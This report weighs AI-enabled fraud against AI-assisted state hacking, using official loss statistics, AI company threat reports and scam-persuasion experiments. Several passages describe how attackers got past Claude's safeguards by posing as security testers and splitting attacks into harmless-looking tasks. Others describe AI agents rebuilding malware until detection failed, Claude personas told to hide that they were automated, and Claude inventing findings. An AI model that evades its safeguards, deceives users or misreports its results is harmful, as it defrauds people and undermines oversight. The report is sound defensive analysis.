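# Is AI-enabled fraud a larger present harm than AI-assisted state hacking?

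## What is being compared and what the official figures count

AI-enabled fraud is the use of AI-made text, voices, images, identities or automated chat to cheat people or firms out of money. AI-assisted state hacking is intrusion into computer systems by or for a government, using AI for part of the work. The question of which does more harm now matters because governments and companies have to divide limited money and skilled staff between defending against the two.

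Fraud and state hacking are hard to compare because fraud victims lose a sum of money, which some report to an authority, while a ministry loses no money when a foreign service secretly copies its mail.

### The scams, the hacking and the crime in between

In a romance scam, the scammer builds a false relationship, usually online, and then asks for money. In an investment scam, the scammer sells a stake in something worthless or non-existent. In a romance-investment scam, also called pig-butchering, the false friend or lover steers the victim to a fake investment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes how the cryptocurrency version usually works. The scammers make contact through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app and quickly move the conversation to a private messaging service. The victim pays into a fake trading platform, sees fake profits there, and is offered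 loans to invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw, the scammers demand "taxes" and fees, then vanish. Some victims later lose more money to people who offer to recover the first loss.

A job scam uses a fake job offer to get the victim to pay fees or unwittingly move stolen money. In a task scam, one kind of job scam, the scammers pay small sums for fake online work, then demand deposits before they will pay more. Many of these operations run from scam compounds, which are guarded sites, often in Southeast Asia. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal enterprises in that region that use trafficked people as forced labour.

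Criminals can use AI at almost any stage of a fraud. The FBI lists profiles and scripts written by chat generators, cloned voices of relatives in distress, fake videos of celebrity endorsements, and thousands of conversations worded differently for each target.

Governments hack to spy, to steal designs, to prepare the disruption of power grids or shipping and, in North Korea's case, to raise money. The North Korean IT worker scheme has features of both state hacking and fraud. Thousands of North Koreans with ties to the state have applied for remote jobs abroad and sent their pay home, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), and some turned to extortion once their employers found them out. The scheme benefits a government, as state hacking does, but it relies on false identities, and workers who are hired receive a login and don't need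 to break in. Any tally of harm on both sides should at least count the scheme only once.

Comparing AI-enabled fraud with state hacking also leaves out criminal intrusion, which means breaking into systems for profit, as in ransomware (locking a victim's files until it pays) or data extortion (threatening to publish stolen files). Criminals are clearly using AI for this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, who used the company's Claude models to steal data for extortion. One of them took login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers of a software provider in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. At an airline, the intruders reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

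AI-driven break-ins committed for money should be counted as neither fraud nor state hacking. Either side of the argument could be tempted to include them, because their motive resembles that of fraud and their method resembles that of state hacking.

Some fraud also involves hacking. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a firm to wire money, sometimes using a hacked mailbox. It counts as fraud here because the firm loses the money when someone is deceived into sending it.

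### The FBI's complaint data

The most detailed official count comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), an FBI office that has taken complaints from the public since 2000. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, and victims reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI classes $17.7 billion of those losses, about 85%, as cyber-enabled fraud, which covers fraud committed using the internet or other technology, whether or not AI was involved.

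The 2025 report is the first to include figures for AI. It records 22,364 complaints involving AI (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (about 4.3% of all reported losses). Without earlier figures for comparison, these cannot show whether AI-enabled fraud is growing.

The share varies a good deal by type of crime. The percentages below come from dividing the FBI's AI figures by its overall ones.

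| Crime type | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | $363 million | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Confidence/romance | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech/customer support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
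| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment scams make up about 70% of the AI total. The romance figure looks surprisingly small, but the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so a romance-investment scam filed under "investment" is not counted as romance. The AI figures by crime type add up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, less than the headline totals, so each crime's share is approximate.

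The mean loss per AI complaint is about $40,000, roughly double the $20,699 for complaints in general. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, because investment scams dominate the AI group and take far more from each victim than most other crimes do. Investment complaints that mention AI report an average loss of about $145,000, compared with about $118,500 for all investment complaints. The use of AI may explain this smaller gap, but people who lose more may also write fuller complaints and so be more likely to mention AI.

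The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". The label is used for tracking, and FBI data pages describe it as available only after a complaint already has another crime type. The $893 million is therefore the amount lost in complaints that mention AI, which could overstate or understate losses from AI-enabled fraud.

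Victims miss AI because they see only the message, not how it was made. A fluent, affectionate text reads the same whether a worker in a scam compound typed it, pasted it from a script or had a chatbot write it. Good AI output is also the least likely to arouse suspicion, so complaints that mention AI probably over-represent clumsy fakes and cases where the victim later learned that AI was used.

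Victims can also think AI was used when it wasn't. People have doctored audio and video for decades, as the FBI points out, and a poor connection can put a speaker's lips out of sync with the sound. The definition also allows another kind of false positive, because someone who paid into a fake "AI trading" platform would naturally mention AI in the complaint, even if people wrote every message. The FBI does not estimate how often either mistake happens.

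AI complaints account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment losses, which the FBI describes as "demonstrating that many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That conclusion is plausible, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because the figures would be the same if most of those scams had used no AI. In *AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, the trade publication SecureWorld (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure probably is too low, since AI text is hard to spot, but it isn't strictly a floor because it can include false positives.

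### Other totals, and the multiplied ones

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, counts fraud losses separately. Its officials told a congressional committee in March 2026 that consumers had reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, in roughly 3 million reports (Crowdfund Insider, *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year*, 2026). The 2024 total was $12.5 billion.

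Adding the FTC's total to the FBI's would count some people twice. A victim can report to both agencies, and the FTC's database also draws on nearly 180 other sources, including government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The totals also differ in scope, since the FBI's includes data breaches and ransomware. The agencies roughly agree on the largest category, investment scams. AARP, the American association for older people, puts the FTC's figure for these at $7.9 billion, compared with the FBI's $8.6 billion.

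Most victims report to nobody, and several organisations have tried to correct for that. The largest recent numbers come from the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), which puts the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion and the AI part at $6.3 billion. Neither estimate rests on new evidence about losses. The federation took a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of financial fraud victims had reported to law enforcement, turned that into a multiplier of 7.1, and applied it to the FBI's figures:

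- $20.877 billion × 7.1 = $148.2 billion
- $893 million × 7.1 = $6.3 billion

The AI estimate is therefore the FBI figure scaled up only for under-reporting. The multiplier accounts for victims who never complained, but it doesn't correct complaints that were mislabelled because the victim didn't notice the AI or wrongly suspected it.

The survey behind the multiplier predates today's chatbots by five years. It counted people, but the federation applies the result to dollars, which is valid only if victims who don't report lose as much on average as those who do. Someone who has lost a retirement fund seems more likely to go to the police than someone who has lost $80, and if so, the multiplier is too high for dollar losses. It might equally be too low. The federation calls 7.1 conservative and points to studies with reporting rates of 4–5%, which would imply multipliers of 20 to 25. *Five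 Fraud Stats From 2025* quotes an FTC estimate, with its own adjustment for unreported fraud, of $196 billion for a single year, nearly 16 times the $12.5 billion reported for 2024.

True losses to fraud are surely several times the reported ones, but the exact multiple is close to guesswork. Any estimate for AI-enabled fraud also depends on an unreliable label. Applying the same multiplier to AI-enabled fraud and to all fraud doesn't change AI's share, which is still 4.3% ($6.3 billion out of $148.2 billion).

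The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), also contains a plain error. It states that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the FBI's total already included the AI complaints.

### Why espionage has no comparable figure

All these totals are American, and none has an equivalent for state hacking. The complaint centre accepts reports of economic espionage, according to an FBI leaflet, but the FBI's table of losses by crime type has no line for it. Dollar figures exist for a few state thefts. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which is more than the AI total for that year. The FBI published this as a warning about one theft, not as part of a yearly series.

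A statistical series on losses from state hacking would be hard to build even if someone tried. Successful spying goes unnoticed, sometimes for years. Victims that do find out, and the agencies that help them, often have reasons to keep quiet. The value of a stolen negotiating position or drone design also depends on what the thief later does with it, so the victim has no amount to report.

The figures for ordinary break-ins have a milder form of the same problem. The five crime types that the FBI groups as cyber threats (data breach, ransomware, malware, SIM swap and botnet) add up to about $518 million in reported losses. Ransomware accounts for only $32 million of that, and the FBI warns that this figure is artificially low because it leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside repair firms, and because some victims report no loss at all. A ratio between the $17.7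 billion for fraud and the $32 million for ransomware would mean very little, since the two figures don't measure the same thing.

Without money figures, people sometimes use Microsoft's breakdown of attackers' motives. In its 2025 report on digital threats, Microsoft found that extortion or ransomware drove at least 52% of attacks with known motives, while attacks purely for espionage made up 4%. The figures cover July 2024 to June 2025 and come from the company's incident-response team, which organisations call in after a breach. Microsoft's *The state of cyber defense* gives a fuller split of 37% data theft, 33% extortion, 19% ransomware or destructive activity, and 4% espionage. The shares for extortion and for ransomware or destructive activity add up to the same 52%.

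These figures show that crime outweighs spying only as a count of break-ins. They do not measure scams. A retired teacher who sends her savings to a fake trading platform has no corporate network for Microsoft to investigate, so her case is not in the data. Nearly all of the 52% is criminal intrusion, which falls on neither side of this comparison. The percentages also count incidents regardless of size, so a stolen customer list counts as much as a stolen defence plan. The incident-response team never sees spying that goes undetected, and some of the 37% under data theft may have been spying that investigators could not attribute to a government.

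These percentages also do not separate attacks that used AI from attacks that did not. A newer source, *The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026* (Microsoft, 2026), reports that in the year to June 2026 the volume of AI-orchestrated intrusions remained low and people still gave meaningful direction in most complex operations. This is a judgement about how attackers work and does not separate criminals from states, so it does not update the 52% and 4% figures.

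### What AI companies can see

The other main source of evidence is the threat report, a company's published account of misuse that it detected and stopped. The company that runs a model can see things no police force can, such as what an attacker asked for and which steps the model, rather than a person, carried out. Anthropic combines technical safeguards with a threat intelligence team that investigates misuse, shuts it down and shares what it learned with authorities and other companies. Its September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including state-linked espionage and scams.

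Such reports cannot give rates, because they include only the misuse that a company detects on its own model. They miss offenders who run a downloaded model on their own machines. The company's safeguards are also unlikely to catch every kind of misuse equally well, and they probably detect hacking more readily than fraud. A request to scan a defence ministry's mail servers is suspicious on its face, whereas a romance scam may consist of thousands of ordinary-looking requests, such as making a message to a girlfriend sound warmer.

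Investigators also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Government hacking is notable almost by definition, so it is more likely to be written up than a routine scam such as a fake dating profile. Comparing the number of published state and scam cases would therefore mostly measure what investigators thought worth writing up.

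Anthropic tries to estimate uplift, the extra speed, scale or success that AI gives an attacker. It judges this case by case, by how much faster, wider and deeper each operation went. This can show that a technique works and that real offenders use it. But a company monitoring its own model usually cannot see how much money a victim sent, or what a foreign ministry did with the mail it stole.

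## The case that fraud does more harm now

The argument for ranking fraud first starts with its many victims, who are losing money now and can say how much. Americans alone reported $17.7 billion in losses to cyber-enabled fraud in 2025. AI matters to the argument because language and labour have always limited scams. A scammer's clumsy English puts off many English-speaking targets, and one worker can keep up only so many conversations at a time.

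Heiding and Lermen's *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) says that language models let attackers overcome language barriers and hold trust-building conversations at scale, "fundamentally transforming fraud economics". Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, by Ontario's securities regulator (the OSC), describes generative AI as "turbocharging" common investment scams.

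Both write about fraud without comparing it to espionage. Their claims support ranking fraud as the larger harm only if AI is making scams cheaper or more convincing. Evidence on whether it is comes from AI companies, people who have worked in scam compounds, experiments and criminals' forums.

### From first contact to payment

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) divides scams into the ping (first contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). It applies this scheme to a network that very likely originated in Cambodia and probably worked in or around Poipet, a city that news reports have often linked to scam compounds. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and announced in July 2026 that it had banned the network's accounts.

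For the ping, the scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages on WhatsApp and Telegram, and to research material for fake dating profiles. For the zing, they used romantic language, promised "risk-free" returns and told targets to keep the conversation secret. Some of the dating personas then brought up cryptocurrency or gold trading. For the sting, the scammers told victims to pay a deposit or an activation fee and send a screenshot of the transfer. Other users in the network posed as gambling sites offering bonuses, or as police demanding fines. They also generated forged passports, legal notices and confirmations of share purchases to back up their stories.

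Some of the material pointed to forced labour. Users made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals, accommodation and visas. They also kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any particular person. If workers were held there by debt or force, they are also victims of the fraud business, and figures for fraud losses do not include the harm done to them.

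OpenAI does not know how much money the network took. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims lost thousands of dollars each, but OpenAI could not verify this.

Scammers running a fake dating agency for Indonesian men automated more of the work. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), they very likely operated from Cambodia. They bought social media advertisements for the agency, "Klub Romantis", targeting men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and sent him on to Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT handled the conversation alongside automated software. A "mentor" pressed the target to complete increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a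 VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill", and had ChatGPT write daily reports with an estimated kill value for each target.

In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at early-2026 exchange rates it was closer to $1,200. The company thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' messages suggest they were taking in thousands of dollars a day. If both are roughly right, the average victim lost perhaps a few hundred dollars. The average loss in investment complaints to the FBI is far higher, at six figures, so the number of victims is a poor measure of the damage unless the type of scam is also known.

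In June 2025, OpenAI had exposed a simpler task scam, also linked to Cambodia. It began with unsolicited text messages offering implausibly high returns for little work. Another group, very likely also Cambodian, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its members posed as lawyers who could recover the losses, ran a website impersonating the FBI's complaint centre, and used ChatGPT to make a fake New York bar membership card.

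None of these schemes needed AI to exist. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that most of the scammers the company caught were adding AI to old methods, and that most of their requests were for simple things like translation. But translation matters a good deal to a scam operation that works across borders. In the Indonesian case, it let Chinese-speaking supervisors manage Indonesian-speaking staff. In another case, scammers made up a conversation among half a dozen investors discussing their trades, translated it from Chinese in one block, and showed it to targets who joined a WhatsApp investment group.

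The Indonesian scammers found their targets through targeted advertising. OpenAI concluded that this advertising was a key driver of the scam and that AI-made content did not seem decisive on its own.

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The estimate doesn't compare the money saved with the money stolen, and OpenAI presumably fails to detect some scammers.

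### Dating apps filled with AI personas

A case Anthropic uncovered in April 2026 is the best evidence that AI can replace scam labour. A China-based studio had built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and filled them with personas run by Claude. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages, or about 170,000 a day. A person sending one message every 30 seconds for a 12-hour shift would send 1,440, so the same output would have taken nearly 120 people working every day.

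The apps targeted Americans and showed them a feed with about three AI personas for every real person. Users had no way to tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up a quota, and users spent in-app coins to refill it. The studio instructed Claude never to disclose that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect bots.

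The personas couldn't take live video calls or follow users back on social media, so the studio recruited gig workers to do both, which made the apps look genuine. A small model from another company suggested three replies at a time to these workers, who tapped one.

In 2025, Anthropic found a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages as a service for other scammers. The company saw the 2026 case as a much larger operation that used no new technique.

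Anthropic gives no figure for what users spent. Someone who buys coins to keep chatting probably loses far less than someone who moves a pension into a fake trading platform, and some of the 25,000 may have paid nothing. But there was also non-financial harm, since some users disclosed serious illness or acute distress to a persona they had been told was a real person.

### AI in the scam compounds

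Scam compounds still rely on large workforces. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. They included 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in other roles such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and building trust with them, mostly by text and from scripts. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

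The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a rough draft or a victim's messages and got back a more polished version, a translation or a suggested reply. At least three-quarters of the 34 also described deepfake faces or voices, typically made with face-swapping software for a short video call to convince a victim that the persona was real. An AI specialist in one syndicate said of language models, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing."

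AI has removed much of the language limit in these compounds, but not the labour limit. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described trials of automation, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once, and none reported a fully automated scam. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as AI prices fall and police put more pressure on the compounds, but they expect people to keep handling the final extraction of money, which syndicates consider too important to delegate.

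The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample is not random, and 34 people cannot represent the more than 500 suspected sites the team identified. Still, it would be odd for all 34 to report ChatGPT use if it were rare in the compounds.

These businesses were very profitable before they had chatbots. The researchers cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion through scam-linked cryptocurrency accounts in four years. Language models became the compounds' main writing tool only in 2024, so much of that money probably came from scams that people wrote without AI.

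### Whether AI makes deception work better

Cheap translation and labour help a scammer even if AI messages are no more persuasive than human ones. Several experiments have tested persuasion itself.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails, which trick people into following a harmful link, to 101 volunteers recruited mainly around universities. The volunteers expected targeted marketing. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

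| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI only matched the experts. Its large lead over ordinary spam was partly due to personalisation, since the AI researched each recipient online, while the spam only mentioned a research seminar in passing. Each group had about 25 people, so the true click rate behind the 54% result could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters.

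The AI's clearer advantage was cost, because it could write a separate email for each person at little expense. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, which worked because everyone in it was a student or researcher. According to the study's economic model, automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable with large audiences, though this estimate isn't based on criminals' actual earnings.

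In later work, Heiding and Lermen found that AI-generated phishing emails compromised 11% of 108 senior volunteers, or about 12 people. We can't tell from this figure alone whether human-written emails would have compromised fewer.

Gressel and colleagues tested trust over a longer period, having 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages for a week with two partners they believed were people. One was an AI agent that added typing errors, broke up its messages and waited before replying. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scam playbooks. The volunteers trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would be unlikely if people trusted the two equally). They also sent it most of their messages.

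On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% (10 people) and the human partner 18% (4 people). The two recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which may explain part of the gap. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and experienced scammers might have done better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

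The Ontario Securities Commission's experiment came closer to measuring financial loss. More than 2,000 Canadians divided a hypothetical $10,000 among six investment offers on a simulated social media feed, and they put 22% more into AI-enhanced scams than into conventional ones. People may be less careful with imaginary money, but that would apply to both kinds of scam, so the difference between the two is more informative than the amounts. The commission also tested a simulated browser plug-in that flagged high-risk offers, and it cut investment in the scams by 31%.

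The best evidence that AI can persuade people to part with real money is indirect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the last one, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, because coached experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. The donations were real, but they went to a well-known charity. A scammer has to persuade people to trust a stranger or an unknown trading platform, and often has to keep them paying for weeks.

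Simulations are further removed from actual losses. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), language models play both sides of an online marketplace scam in which the seller takes payment in advance. This can show whether a model will go along with a fraud, but not whether a person would pay. None of these experiments measured money lost to a real scam, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve one that did.

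### What criminals say about AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found plenty of interest in AI among cybercriminals but patchy and largely ineffective adoption. AI made the most difference in businesses that already relied on automation, including social media bots, spam websites and some romance scams. The study drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, where criminals would probably be discussing AI if it had transformed fraud. The researchers read 3,202 threads closely, and later another sample of 575 from data running to July 2026.

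This evidence only partly supports the case that fraud does more harm now. These criminals got the most out of AI in fraud and similar schemes, while the researchers saw little change in the technical side of hacking. But even in fraud, they describe existing practices intensifying rather than fundamentally changing.

AI also made some scams harder to run. Forum users complained that people had become warier of automated chat and that some lonely people now talked to chatbots instead of scammers. Some users advised charging more for conversation with a real person. If many scammers adopt the same tools, they may compete for fewer willing targets, and total losses could rise much less than the number of messages.

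Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, found even less talk of AI on Dread, a large darknet forum. They searched 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities, written between February 2018 and January 2026, for 32 AI-related expressions. Only 1,102 matched, or 0.30%. Mentions rose from 1.4 a month to 29.1 after ChatGPT's release, but 62% of them were in a single community devoted to hacking. The community that discusses exploiting banks had three mentions in total, and the one for money laundering had five. Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where criminals share knowledge, but that word seems too strong because the highest share in any of them is about 1%.

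Both studies measure what criminals write about, which can differ a lot from what they do. A worker who pastes a victim's message into ChatGPT has no particular reason to post about it on a forum. The Dread communities deal mainly in stolen cards, forged documents and bank fraud, not romance-investment scams. Hughes and colleagues say their data offer little direct insight into AI use in corporate and consumer fraud, which seems confined to more professional groups. The forum evidence therefore counts against the idea that AI has changed every kind of fraud, but it doesn't contradict what the 34 insiders said about the compounds.

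## The case that state hacking does more harm now

State hackers have even less reason than scammers to discuss their tools on forums, so most public evidence about their use of AI comes from threat reports and government agencies.

The argument for ranking state hacking first is that governments can use stolen defence, diplomatic and identity data to do lasting damage that doesn't appear in complaint data. A bank can replace a stolen card within days, but a drone maker can't easily redesign a product after an enemy army gets the plans, and citizens can't change their dates of birth. AI strengthens the argument if it lets spies break into more targets than their trained staff could by hand.

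Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, comes close to making this case. He told an audience at the defence think tank RUSI that Britain was in a contest with capable adversaries, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. Horne's figure of 75% for hostile states' share of attacks on UK infrastructure covers attacks with and without AI. It is far higher than Microsoft's 4% for espionage, mainly because power stations and hospitals attract different attackers from the average company.

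Anthropic's threat intelligence team thinks the main danger of AI is that it lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer people at every stage of a break-in. The team is less worried that AI will invent new ways in. Neither Horne nor Anthropic compares the resulting harm with the harm from fraud.

### The November 2025 espionage case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its AI programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" in this attribution, but Anthropic did not publish its evidence.

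The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

People chose the targets. They got around Claude's training against harmful work by posing as employees of security firms running defensive tests, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. After a person approved the break-in, it collected passwords, moved between systems and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. A person made the final decision about what to take. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

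Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, without defining a unit of work. In its two worked examples, Claude ran for one to six hours and the operator spent two to 20 minutes reviewing and approving. People therefore accounted for about 1–14% of the combined time. But machine hours and human hours aren't equivalent, and choosing a target may take a minute and matter more than anything that follows. The estimate also probably leaves out the work of building the attack software.

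Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. These mistakes slowed the group, whose operators had to check Claude's results. Anthropic called the mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What the critics doubted

Security researchers raised objections within days. The report included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as server addresses) that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, also criticised the lack of indicators and said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos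 Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get models to follow instructions so reliably when everyone else got refusals or misleading answers.

Anthropic has since conceded much of Beaumont's point about novelty. It had already acknowledged in its original report that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the group with other accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The group used 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. The company's researchers argue that the novelty lay in having an AI agent (a model that takes a series of actions on its own) link those techniques into one operation.

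The same analysis shows how unusual this was. Of 832 banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026, 69% used AI to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. The accounts belonged to criminals as well as suspected state hackers, and Anthropic included only those with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for state hackers in general. But they suggest that most attackers still used AI more to prepare attacks than to carry them out.

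The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose within the year, from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic devised the risk score itself, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

Tentler's doubt about what models can do looks much weaker now, because government tests have since shown rapid gains in autonomous hacking and Google has seen another suspected Chinese group use AI agents against real companies. Neither finding confirms the 80–90% estimate for the GTG-1002 campaign. The objection about indicators also still applies, since outsiders cannot check the case against their own records.

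### A Russian-linked campaign with identifiable thefts

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives much more detail about a campaign the company calls GTG-20006, including indicators of compromise. Anthropic links the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator spoke Russian, and the methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage.

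The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, embassies, military intelligence bodies and defence companies. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the campaign as having "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that appeared only in the attackers' plans or scans. The confirmed thefts are a better guide to the damage:

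| Victim | What the attackers took |
|---|---|
| At least two makers of drone components | Mailboxes, copied in bulk |
| Maker of a drone vision system | A complete software development kit |
| At least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute | Mail records |
| A North African government technology authority | More than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies |

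The attackers spent several days taking the drone software apart. They worked out how the product was built, which parts and suppliers it depended on, and details of a model the company hadn't announced. That information could help a country at war with Ukraine copy the system, defeat it or disrupt its supply. Anthropic doesn't report whether Russia has used the information in any of these ways.

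The group also targeted individuals. It compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and tried to infect guests' devices, particularly those of Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026, so this part of Anthropic's account has some outside support. The group also took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

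AI helped at every stage, from researching targets and sending deceptive emails to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer recognised it. People stepped in mainly to improve the automated process.

Detection normally slows an attacker, who has to replace the exposed tool. Anthropic argues that AI now lets capable attackers rebuild their tools faster than defenders can respond. But it qualifies this with "at least in theory", and it gives no figures for how quickly or how often the rebuilt malware escaped detection.

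This campaign is stronger evidence of serious present harm than GTG-1002. Anthropic identifies what the attackers stole, and much of it would be useful to a government for years. A group with this record could probably have carried out some of the thefts without AI, though perhaps more slowly or against fewer targets.

### When is a hacker a state hacker?

Another case in the September report, GTG-10007, is harder to classify. Anthropic calls it a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, and identified two of the operators as undergraduates studying computing and communications. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

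The group targeted roughly 50 organisations in fields including education, energy, finance and government. It took student data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also had Claude search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. One of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A model's findings can be false, but the group used its own lab to confirm several flaws in a major security product.

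Some of the group's activity looks like work for a government. Its AI agents probed foreign ministries and diplomatic agencies, and collected military doctrine, regional defence reporting and material from US military websites. Anthropic says the collected material matched state intelligence priorities. But Anthropic names no government sponsor, and the operators did their hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, which is an odd focus for a foreign intelligence service.

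The students may have been contractors, or they may have hoped to sell their discoveries or impress an employer. Their work counts as state hacking only if they did it for a government, and the published evidence doesn't establish whether they did. Anthropic identified them as two members of a larger group, so CyberScoop overstates their role when it describes the operation as an exploit foundry run by two undergraduates.

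Investigators used to treat a sophisticated operation as a sign of state backing. Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable, since AI gives individuals and criminal groups abilities that once required a skilled team. This makes state hacking harder to measure. Analysts will overstate the damage done by states if they attribute every advanced break-in to a government, and they will miss hacking by state contractors if they wait for proof of sponsorship.

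### Google's findings, from saving time to running attacks

Reports from Google's threat intelligence group follow the change over a longer period. The November 2025 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* found that attackers had moved beyond using AI just to save time, and that some had begun to use malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The February 2026 edition still emphasised productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

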